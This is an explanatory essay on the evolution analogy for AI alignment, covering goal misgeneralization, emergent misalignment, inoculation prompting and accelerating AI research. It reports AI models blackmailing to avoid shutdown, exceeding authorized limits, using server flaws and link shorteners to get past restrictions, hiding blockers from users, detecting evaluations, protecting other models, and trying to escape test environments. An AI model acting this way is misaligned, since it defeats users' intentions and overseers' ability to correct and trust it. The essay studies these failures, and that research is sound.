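Pope judges how AI-led research would affect alignment by looking at the effects of human-led research. He lists eight alignment methods, including training on human ratings, and eleven recent advances in ability, such as better ways to balance a model's size against its data and to run it with less precise numbers. Across the 88 pairs, he expects no advance to ruin any method, though some would cause trouble. For instance, if a model gained a system for looking things up, engineers might have to find new settings for training it on ratings. The researchers behind these advances weren't trying to keep alignment methods working, so Pope thinks a little effort would reduce the interference further. The main exception he sees is methods that depend on the details of a network's internal structure, since a new design could make them useless. He also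 recommends measuring the interference by picking a pair at random and testing whether the advance weakens the method.

Pope worries more about AI that makes its own training data, because a model's values come mostly from its data. Switching to a different version of gradient descent should hardly affect how nice the model is. But if each model trains on the output of the one before, a series of small changes could move later models away from human values. He still considers the risk manageable, because training a model to act in a certain way mostly makes it act similarly in similar situations, and a model can't get far in a new field without collecting new data from it.

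One commenter accepted that the advances on Pope's list looked harmless but thought they were too small to be informative, since larger ones would change more of the system at once. Another participant pointed out that the pessimists' argument is more about new abilities than new training methods. Pessimists expect many abilities to arrive at nearly the same time and to have effects unlike those of earlier ones. For example, learning to translate French gives a chatbot no new reason to stop being polite, but learning to deceive the people who rate its answers gives it a way around the method that made it polite. Today's methods are compatible with today's advances, which is encouraging about abilities like translation but provides little evidence about abilities like deception.

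### What nobody knows about culture

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that Pope's history was somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass on a good deal without genes. Parents teach their young, the young imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. In two areas of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes this as a sign that brains had a lot of circuitry for imitation long before humans appeared. If passing on more would have been so valuable, it is odd that animals had not already evolved to do it.

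Kulveit suggests that the change may have been in the ideas themselves. Once ideas spread to new people faster than they die out, culture becomes a second evolutionary search across many brains, which can produce things like fire use, symbols and trade. If each person who knows a technique teaches it to an average of 0.9 others, 100 experts dwindle to 35 after ten generations. With an average of 1.1, they grow to 259. A slight improvement in brains or living conditions could therefore have had an abrupt effect, even if people had long been able to imitate each other.

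In Kulveit's most extreme illustration, a fantasy creature can gain a large advantage by repeating one exact 128-bit spell. It has always had enough memory to learn the spell and lacks only the words. Nobody knows how closely real history resembled this, partly because some ten thousand generations of culture have since reshaped human genes. Modern children's talent for learning from adults may be a result of culture rather than its cause, just as a chihuahua's loyalty is a result of domestication.

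A commenter defended Pope by arguing that a dam contains no instructions and that imitation copies an action without the reason for it. On this version of Pope's account, other animals may pass things on, but they don't keep improving them. That is consistent with most of Kulveit's examples, but it doesn't explain what allowed the improvement to start. Pope's argument needs that explanation, because he tells readers to disregard evolution only if they understand the mechanism and know that AI development lacks it. Kulveit shares Pope's distrust of strong conclusions drawn from evolution and doesn't conclude that AI will leap ahead, but he thinks AI learning has obvious room for improvement. Someone could teach GPT-4 a new idea in one conversation and find that the model knew nothing about it in the next, which looks rather like the loss at death that Pope says developers have avoided.

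### AI research as a kind of culture

Pope accepts that AI could improve quickly by contributing to AI research or by producing training data. Mowshowitz objected that AIs contributing to research are doing what humans did when they worked out how to train other humans, and that AIs producing training data are doing what parents and teachers do for children. In his view, these are the same mechanisms that Pope credits with humanity's rise, so AI could also use them to make a sharp left turn.

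Pope answered that AI research resembles human culture only slightly, because people never redesigned their own brains while culture was taking off. He granted that data AIs generate themselves is a closer match, but said it would not recover a comparable amount of wasted learning. He also argued that one has to work out cause and effect for each route, because a route's danger is not proportional to its resemblance to human history.

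Mowshowitz and Pope disagreed partly about what counts as a sharp left turn. Mowshowitz thought the fast progress that Pope allowed for was already "a sharp enough left turn". Pope replied that the term also requires existing alignment to break. Mowshowitz then doubted that methods tested on models of similar ability would work on much more capable ones, and Pope said he had claimed only that AI-led research would not cause misalignment by itself. That claim is easier to defend but less reassuring, because AI-led research could still bring misalignment sooner if more capable AI tends to be misaligned for some other reason.

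### Learning without new lessons

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he still expects something like a sharp left turn. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, published in January 2025, he imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games, improves similarly by playing against itself, because the rules determine who won. An AI doing mathematics can check its proofs with software. But people developed mathematics without such software, by judging which ideas were plausible and fitted together, and they can judge ideas the same way in law, economics and military strategy.

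Progress of this kind needs people to produce ideas, select the good ones and build on them. Byrnes objects that Pope's account covers only the production and transmission of ideas. An AI that produces ideas but selects them poorly fills the internet with nonsense unless a person does the selecting. An AI that could produce, select and build on ideas could go far beyond existing human knowledge.

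Pope had considered this possibility in his reply to Mowshowitz, where he described a loop in which a model produces many answers, a judge picks the best, and the model trains on those. In chess this can go on for a very long time. In most other fields, he argued, the judge's scores eventually stop tracking real quality, and the loop stops helping. Byrnes thinks judgement can itself improve with practice, as it does in mathematicians. He also rejects Pope's suggestion that the supply of new data limits how far an AI can get, arguing that some scientists learn far more than others from each measurement, and that many discoveries could still be made from published papers that nobody has analysed properly. The two disagree about how long a system can keep improving in a given field without outside correction, which researchers can measure.

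To explain what this has to do with values, Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev. She designs human brains 100,000 years ago, giving them a learning algorithm and inborn drives such as hunger. She wants people to have high IGF, tests them in Africa, finds that they behave as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking drugs to suppress their hunger and pills to prevent pregnancy, and they satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors.

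Ev sets the learning algorithm and the rewards, as AI developers do, so Pope's complaint that selection works on a different level from gradient descent doesn't apply to her story. The story also doesn't depend on a one-time gain from learning that used to be wasted. Byrnes expects Ev would be even more surprised if she came back after another 100,000 years. People cause the distribution shift themselves, because they keep discovering new options, and each discovery puts their old drives in a situation that Ev never tested.

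Byrnes sees an important difference in that developers can watch their AI, examine its workings and correct it, whereas Ev was absent the whole time. He doubts that supervision will remain close once AIs are discovering things people don't yet understand, though he expects the gain in ability to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. He also distinguishes this gain from AI doing AI research. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains, so an AI might also become far more capable without anyone, including itself, building a better AI.

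### Judging and doing

The researcher Beren Millidge argued the opposite of Soares's claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Millidge noticed a remark in a technical paper that a reward model usually generalizes better than the model trained with it. If that is true in general, an AI's understanding of what people want should generalize further than its ability to achieve it.

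Millidge gives several reasons to think that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them. Developers often make a reward model by adding a small, simple component to a language model, which suggests that judging takes little extra learning. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it, and adults' problems rarely come from mistaking a bad outcome for a good one. A cautious judge can treat anything unfamiliar as bad, but someone pursuing a difficult goal can't avoid everything unfamiliar.

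The small component may owe its success to values already present in the language model underneath. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open-weight reward models and found that they differed significantly on several dimensions of human value. They traced these differences to the models' pretraining. So models do acquire values easily, as Millidge says, but these may not be exactly the values developers asked for.

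Millidge also warns that an AI may find the judge's mistakes if it optimizes directly for the judge's approval. Suppose one plan in a million is excellent, and the judge wrongly rates one bad plan in 10,000 as excellent. An AI that considers 100 plans will probably find neither kind. An AI that considers 10 million will find about 10 excellent plans and 1,000 bad ones that the judge rates just as highly. If it picks among them at random, it will choose a bad one about 99% of the time. The judge is as accurate as before, but it looked reliable earlier because the AI wasn't capable enough to find its errors. Caution helps only if the judge can recognize that these plans are unfamiliar.

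Byrnes accepts that people can have preferences about things nobody can do yet. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against making one. A firm motive to be helpful or obedient can likewise guide an AI in situations far beyond its training, but Byrnes asks whether the motive will stay firm while the AI repeatedly changes its ideas and options. Millidge's examples mostly concern how well an AI can judge, and an AI can judge an outcome correctly without caring about it. Millidge concedes that researchers don't fully understand how to instil values in an AI that both plans and acts from habit.

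### Long reasoning and faster research

Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more on long chains of reasoning, in which a model writes out its working and earns reward for a good result. One of Pope's readers asked whether this came close to meeting his three conditions, since the model does a lot of thinking between changes to its weights. Another replied that the training program can respond to what the model wrote along the way, whereas selection can't put what an animal saw into its offspring's genes. The model also starts each problem with concepts of human values, and a chain of 50,000 words has only about 1/24,000 as many steps as the 1.2 billion brain updates in Pope's calculation.

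Training on long tasks may harm an AI's values even without a sudden gain in ability. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that developers find it harder to predict what a task will reward when the AI has more freedom in how to do it. An AI with humanlike empathy might question whether solving ten million calculus problems is worth its time, and lose out in training to one that cares about nothing else. The outcome presumably depends on what developers reward, since Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues improved a model's results on 44 of 53 other alignment tests by rewarding traits such as truthfulness (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*).

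AI has also begun to speed up AI research, the first of the two routes that Pope accepted. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can't check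 much of this.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than twice as much research labour, as Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Better models come from both more computing power and better methods, so methods alone would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiments). With the same number of experiments, doubling that rate takes 4 times as much labour and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Cotra guesses that the labour multiple needed is currently about 10, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

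Even a tenfold boost is far smaller than the 100,000-fold difference between culture and genes, which would take about 17 successive doublings of the pace to match. So far this fits Pope's forecast of a less abrupt rise. But the boost could compound, because faster research produces better AI researchers, and Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the findings in much the same way and expects such rapid progress to go badly.

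None of these figures measures whether values survive. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Faster progress matters to alignment mainly because it leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes. If a new generation of models arrives every six months and takes three months to test properly, developers have three months left to fix what they find. If a new generation arrived every three months, testing would take up all the time before the next one.

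## What experiments on trained networks show about values outside training

Researchers can rerun a neural network's training with one condition changed, which nobody can do with human evolution. They train a network towards a known goal, put it in conditions that differ from those in training, and compare it with a network trained another way. The earliest such experiments used small agents that play simple games, and later ones used large language models.

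### Agents that kept a proxy

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on randomly generated levels and rewarded it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

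An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it by accident in many levels. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that always went for the coin could have gained up to 44.5 percentage points over the baseline, but this one gained 3.6. That gain may reflect only its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

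The problem was easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. This is what we would expect from the delivery robot, which also needed examples that separated two features. The follow-up paper describes another remedy, which was to let an agent keep learning in the changed levels without any information about reward. That agent turned back for coins where the standard agent got stuck.

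Variety was less effective in a maze where the agent, a mouse, had to find a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese.

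The best parallel to human drives comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a game with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening a chest, which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory at the top of the screen. Keys had been a means to an end, as sex is for reproduction, and the agent kept pursuing them when they no longer served that end. Langosco and colleagues make the comparison with evolution themselves, arguing that a proxy such as food is often easier to learn than the real goal and is rewarded more often.

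The CoinRun agent even acted against its own network's predictions of reward. The network had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which learned to predict reward and helped train the actor. The critic gave high scores to the end of the level, and seeing a coin didn't discernibly change those scores. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest score just before the wall. Pope similarly argues that people don't simply pursue whatever their reward circuitry reinforces.

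*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that nobody set out to create. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order. The researchers replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe its penalties. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of ability rather than a misplaced goal.

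In another of their games, the agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields destroyed monsters but earned no points. An agent trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in games of 200 steps after the monsters were gone. It still gathered some apples, so collecting shields had only partly displaced the goal it was trained on. Games of 100 steps included time after the last monster died, and agents trained on them behaved almost exactly like agents trained on games of 200 steps.

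Shah and colleagues also tested an agent that never stopped learning. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping had always increased its reward, so once it became skilled it usually cut down every tree. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, the agent cut them all down and could never recover. Continued learning can therefore correct a misplaced goal only if the first serious mistake is reversible, and Yudkowsky worries that with powerful AI it may not be.

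Language models can pick up a proxy in the same way. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-weight model, ten example conversations in which a computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then worked out a sum. Gopher correctly solved new sums with one or three unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it responded "What's 6?" before answering. Every example included at least one question, so the examples fitted both "always ask something first" and "ask for what you don't know".

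These failures resemble the human departure from inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), since each learner pursued a proxy instead of the goal. They show that gradient descent can produce this result, so it isn't peculiar to natural selection, but they don't show how often it happens. Shah and colleagues deliberately designed many of their examples to fail, and they call for studies of how often a feature that never varied in training causes problems when it later varies. The game agents also started with no knowledge of the world, and the CoinRun critic's value estimates barely responded to the coin. In that respect the agents were like ancestral humans, who had no concept of IGF, and unlike a language model that learns about honesty from text before anyone trains it to be honest.

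### Narrow training that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a different kind of failure when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

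*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparison groups from that work. Models trained on secure code for the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model drew on what the answers implied about whoever wrote them.

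In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with training data other than code. They trained copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked each copy 44 questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Incorrect advice in any of the subjects produced broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. One model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

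Wang and colleagues got similar results when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so the model couldn't have copied its bad character from someone else's examples. They infer that training can easily produce broad misalignment, perhaps because the model already represents it.

They looked for this representation with a method that breaks a network's activations into millions of separate features. They compared the features before and after the bad training and identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature, and it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misaligned behavior.

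Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. A villain would plausibly write insecure code without warning the user, so giving more weight to that character lowers the loss on thousands of examples at once, but a villain also does many other bad things. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models with downloadable weights. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. A search of a million web documents for the likely origin of these features found stories about villains and domination.

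*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues for a rival explanation, that narrow training wears away the alignment a model already has. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the whole explanation, because training on bad advice misaligned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training about as much as the safety-trained version. Another result is hard to square with the villain explanation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model detects malice even in these answers, though a taste for bad music is not an obvious sign of it.

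Emergent misalignment was also easy to reverse. After Wang and colleagues misaligned a model with 6,000 examples of insecure code, training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, which was unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misconduct decreased but stayed above their original level. Attempts to prevent the problem during training have had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a mild penalty on the relevant features stopped preventing misalignment during a second pass through the data, while blocking the features completely still worked.

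This looks quite unlike the relationship between humans and inclusive genetic fitness. The fine-tuned models kept writing insecure code, as their training rewarded, and extended that behavior to situations their training didn't cover. A closer human comparison is an employee who has to cheat customers every day and gradually becomes dishonest at home too.

The results partly support both sides. MIRI researchers argue that nobody can reliably predict what values training will produce, and few people would have predicted that training on faulty code would produce Nazi sympathies. But the values that appeared were recognizably human ones, learned from human stories, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect alien ones. The results are also consistent with Pope's view that models act similarly in similar situations, if similarity is broad enough to include "things a bad person would do". Such broad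 generalization would help developers if training on a few good acts strengthened a generally good character.

### Changing what the training implies

Developers rarely train a model on bad code deliberately, but they may reward cheating by accident. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose, such as writing a program that passes the available tests without solving the problem. In a study published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking in the company's production training environments could lead to broader misconduct. They greatly reduced this broader misconduct by telling the model in the training prompts that reward hacking was acceptable in those tasks.

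In other experiments, bad behavior spread less beyond the training task. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, it gave no misaligned answers to their main set of questions, though it did become more deceptive in other tests. So learning to cheat doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned, but it can still change how the model behaves on other tasks.

The changed instruction is an example of inoculation prompting, and a harmless experiment by Tan and colleagues shows how it works. They trained a model to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, and it then used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation too. They trained another copy on the same answers but added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction, this copy answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already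 accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general habits.

The same approach worked on insecure code. Models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" showed much less misalignment once the instruction was removed, though they still wrote insecure code. A longer instruction telling the model that its code often had subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors did not. In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings, for example by explicitly asking for code that works only on the given tests. The method reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of useful skills.

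These experiments show that models rewarded for the same behaviour can acquire different values. The same answers can leave a model broadly malicious or mostly well behaved, depending on the context in which it learns them. Developers who know this can influence the outcome by telling a model that a behaviour is acceptable only for now, which natural selection could not do with an organism. But as Yudkowsky has long argued, even a reward that scores every answer correctly doesn't determine which values a model will learn.

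### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such remedies had removed the misalignment or only limited it to certain situations. They asked models ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck, both with and without a cue that resembled the bad training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue could be a request to format the answer as Python. For models trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, the cue was a mention of fishing or the sea.

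| Model and training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

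In the original comparison group, models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching had seemed unharmed. The last row shows that GPT-4.1 trained this way became misaligned when the test questions also mentioned preparing a class. GPT-4o barely did, at 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero whether or not the questions mentioned a class, so that mention alone did not cause the misalignment.

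Inoculation had the same weakness. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without an instruction, most of these models almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without that instruction did so 31% of the time. When given the original instruction again, the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, which suggests that the wording mattered more than the meaning.

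Anthropic's training might reduce this problem because the model learns from its own answers and reasons before it answers. Dubiński and colleagues tested both features with a dataset of obvious lies. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own lies, 11.6% of its answers to the original instruction were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after it trained on another model's lies. Including the reasoning in the training data also helped, but neither change eliminated the problem.

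These models fit MIRI researchers' warning that a mismatch can go unnoticed until conditions change. A developer who asked only ordinary questions would have approved most of them. But the models misbehave when something resembles the bad part of their training, whereas people depart furthest from IGF in surroundings unlike those of their ancestors. The models learned to misbehave in one context and still do so there, so removing bad examples from the data should help. Developers would have to find them all, though, and a mix with only 5% insecure code was enough to leave some misalignment that appeared when the cue was present.

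After 10,000 good chats, GPT-4o still gave a misaligned answer to about 1 cued question in 240. That rate is tolerable in a chatbot that gives bad advice about making money. But it would produce about 4,100 bad decisions in a million similar cases, which could be very serious if the model controlled something important.

### Good conduct that carried over

The most detailed evidence of good values spreading comes from Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 did this. Nearly all of its training in good conduct had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the scenario it worked as an agent that could read and send emails. They concluded that the training hadn't covered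 such work, so the model fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI.

This result fits Soares's prediction better than most, because Claude's abilities carried over from conversation to work as an agent but its good conduct did not fully. However, the researchers found no sign that later reinforcement learning had corrupted the model, and they could fix much of the problem with training data that looked nothing like the test.

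To reduce misconduct, researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI could have acted unethically to achieve its goal but didn't. Across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When they then used examples in which the AI also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

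Training on about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. In the advice examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude helped them think it through, so the model never practised resisting temptation itself. The result depended on the quality of the explanations. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%.

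One plausible reason is that a refusal given without an explanation could come from different motives. A model trained on it could learn to avoid this kind of trap, or to care about the person it would have harmed. An explanation makes the model more likely to learn the second lesson, which also applies to situations that look different. Kutasov and colleagues found evidence for this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from that training it misbehaved much more often than later models did.

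Researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs, few of which resembled the tests. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. Even adding descriptions of unused software tools to ordinary safety training helped good conduct carry over to work as an agent, perhaps because the model stopped associating it only with plain conversation.

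This is much closer to what Pope expects than to the human departure from inclusive genetic fitness (IGF). Humans evolved without being given reasons to value IGF, whereas models that already understand ethical reasoning appear to learn more from a reason than from an example alone. But a model can produce a good explanation without being guided by it. The researchers saw a gap between what their models said "Claude" believed and what the models said they themselves believed, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

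The dangers in the tests are also fictional and fairly small. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged that, and that they can't rule out catastrophic actions in situations they haven't tested. Their results show that good conduct can spread from conversation to fictional emergencies, but not whether it would spread to a situation in which a model really could seize power.

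### How current models behave

Companies also report mixed results on how their models behave in long tasks with real tools. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in programming tasks. For its next model, the company built a test of whether an AI facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorized limits. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra's safer responses extend to agent work and to cases where only the wider context reveals the danger.

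That is a large improvement, and it coincided with better abilities. But a result of zero has limits, as the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges. A model that misbehaves in 1% of cases still has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests in a set of 300. And a perfect score is little evidence of how a model will behave in situations that differ from the test.

OpenAI's November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But in two other tests, they more often failed to tell the user that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, made the omissions much less common. The card also reports more signs that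 GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being evaluated, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This makes good results harder to interpret.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) concerns actions Claude took on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, and got at data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on the pages it could fetch. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

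Most of these actions look like excessive persistence, with the model getting past an obstacle instead of stopping. In the terms of the evolution argument, finishing the task could be the proxy and doing what people want could be the lost goal. However, developers reward models for finishing tasks, so the model may have learned exactly what its training rewarded. The fault would then lie in a badly chosen objective, as with the AI that earned extra points for undetected lies. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from the model's behavior alone. They would have to vary the rewards in training and see whether the persistence changed.

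Some misconduct doesn't fit either description. In case studies from July 2026, Anthropic describes models from several developers acting against their users' instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. It isn't obvious why anyone would reward a model for protecting another one. The behavior could come from an unintended drive of the sort MIRI researchers predict, or from human writing, in which characters often stand by their own kind.

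Developers can at least respond to what they find. After a series of security incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic built a system that detects when a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the system blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Natural selection could not interrupt an ancestral human in the middle of a mistake. This advantage depends on the detector recognizing the misconduct in time, and Anthropic's October report shows that some unintended actions still reached real websites.

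## How much a single historical case can support

Human evolution is a single case. How much it should change forecasts about AI depends on what caused the human outcome and whether the same cause operates in AI training.

### Pope's rule

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind humanity's sharp left turn, and that mechanism doesn't apply to AI development, then nobody should cite evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop, even as an illustration. He thinks the rise of culture meets both conditions. He makes a similar argument about human values, and he is now sceptical by default of any evolutionary analogy about alignment.

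He illustrates the rule with a story about cars. Engineers want to build cars that carry much heavier loads than their prototypes, none of which has ever exploded. Someone warns that the bigger cars might explode, because cars made by a company called EVO-Inc. sometimes did. The engineers discover that EVO-Inc. is run by insane space clowns who use armed landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can avoid the problem by not using landmines, and they have no reason to suspect that cars in general tend to explode.

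Copying EVO-Inc.'s safety lessons could even mislead other engineers. After studying EVO-Inc.'s crashes, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels to stop flying fragments, but the armour would do nothing about the fuel tank, which can catch fire in a crash.

The first condition is easy to meet in the story, because anyone can recognize a landmine. The causes of humanity's rise are harder to identify, as Kulveit's doubts about the history of culture show. Pope's rule is reasonable when both conditions hold, but someone who is only fairly confident of the mechanism can't use the rule to dismiss the human case entirely.

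### Mowshowitz's objection and Pope's answer

Mowshowitz objected that this standard would rule out most reasoning from comparable cases, since a known mechanism rarely applies directly to the next case. He also thought other car makers should learn something from EVO-Inc. If a company had dominated the market and built the best cars so far while using landmines as hubcaps, that would be a reason to doubt that companies notice obvious dangers.

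He then imagined a different history, in which civilization took millions of years to develop and people consciously tried to spread their genes. He argued that it would be crazy if that history didn't change our expectations about AI. The history we actually have must therefore be evidence too.

Pope answered that what matters is whether shared causes play the same role in both cases, not how many similarities there are. For example, in both AI and human history, a stronger optimizer that runs for longer makes more progress. This implies that larger training runs will keep producing better models. It also implies a sudden leap in human history, because culture let people keep much more of what their brains had learned. Someone can therefore accept the shared cause and use it to explain the human leap without having a reason to expect one in AI. Pope considered the imagined history close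 to impossible, and said it would contradict nearly all his models of how optimization produces abilities.

A commenter supported him with an example from politics. Biologists understand why natural selection usually favours individuals over groups, but it doesn't follow that elections can't favour groups, because election rules let people vote for parties.

Mowshowitz accepted that he had interpreted Pope's rule too broadly. He also agreed that if the human outcome was bound to happen, people should discuss the causes that made it so. But he thought most people cite evolution because those causes weren't obvious to them before they saw the result.

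He had also complained that Pope cites parallels between humans and AI when they suggest good outcomes. Pope replied that brains and networks share parts that do similar jobs, so some lessons carry over. For instance, brains need far less data than GPT-4 did, so there must be designs that learn from less data. This is a sound use of a single case, because one example can prove that something is possible. The human departure from inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) likewise proves that a mismatch is possible, but it doesn't show how likely one is elsewhere.

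### The update in numbers

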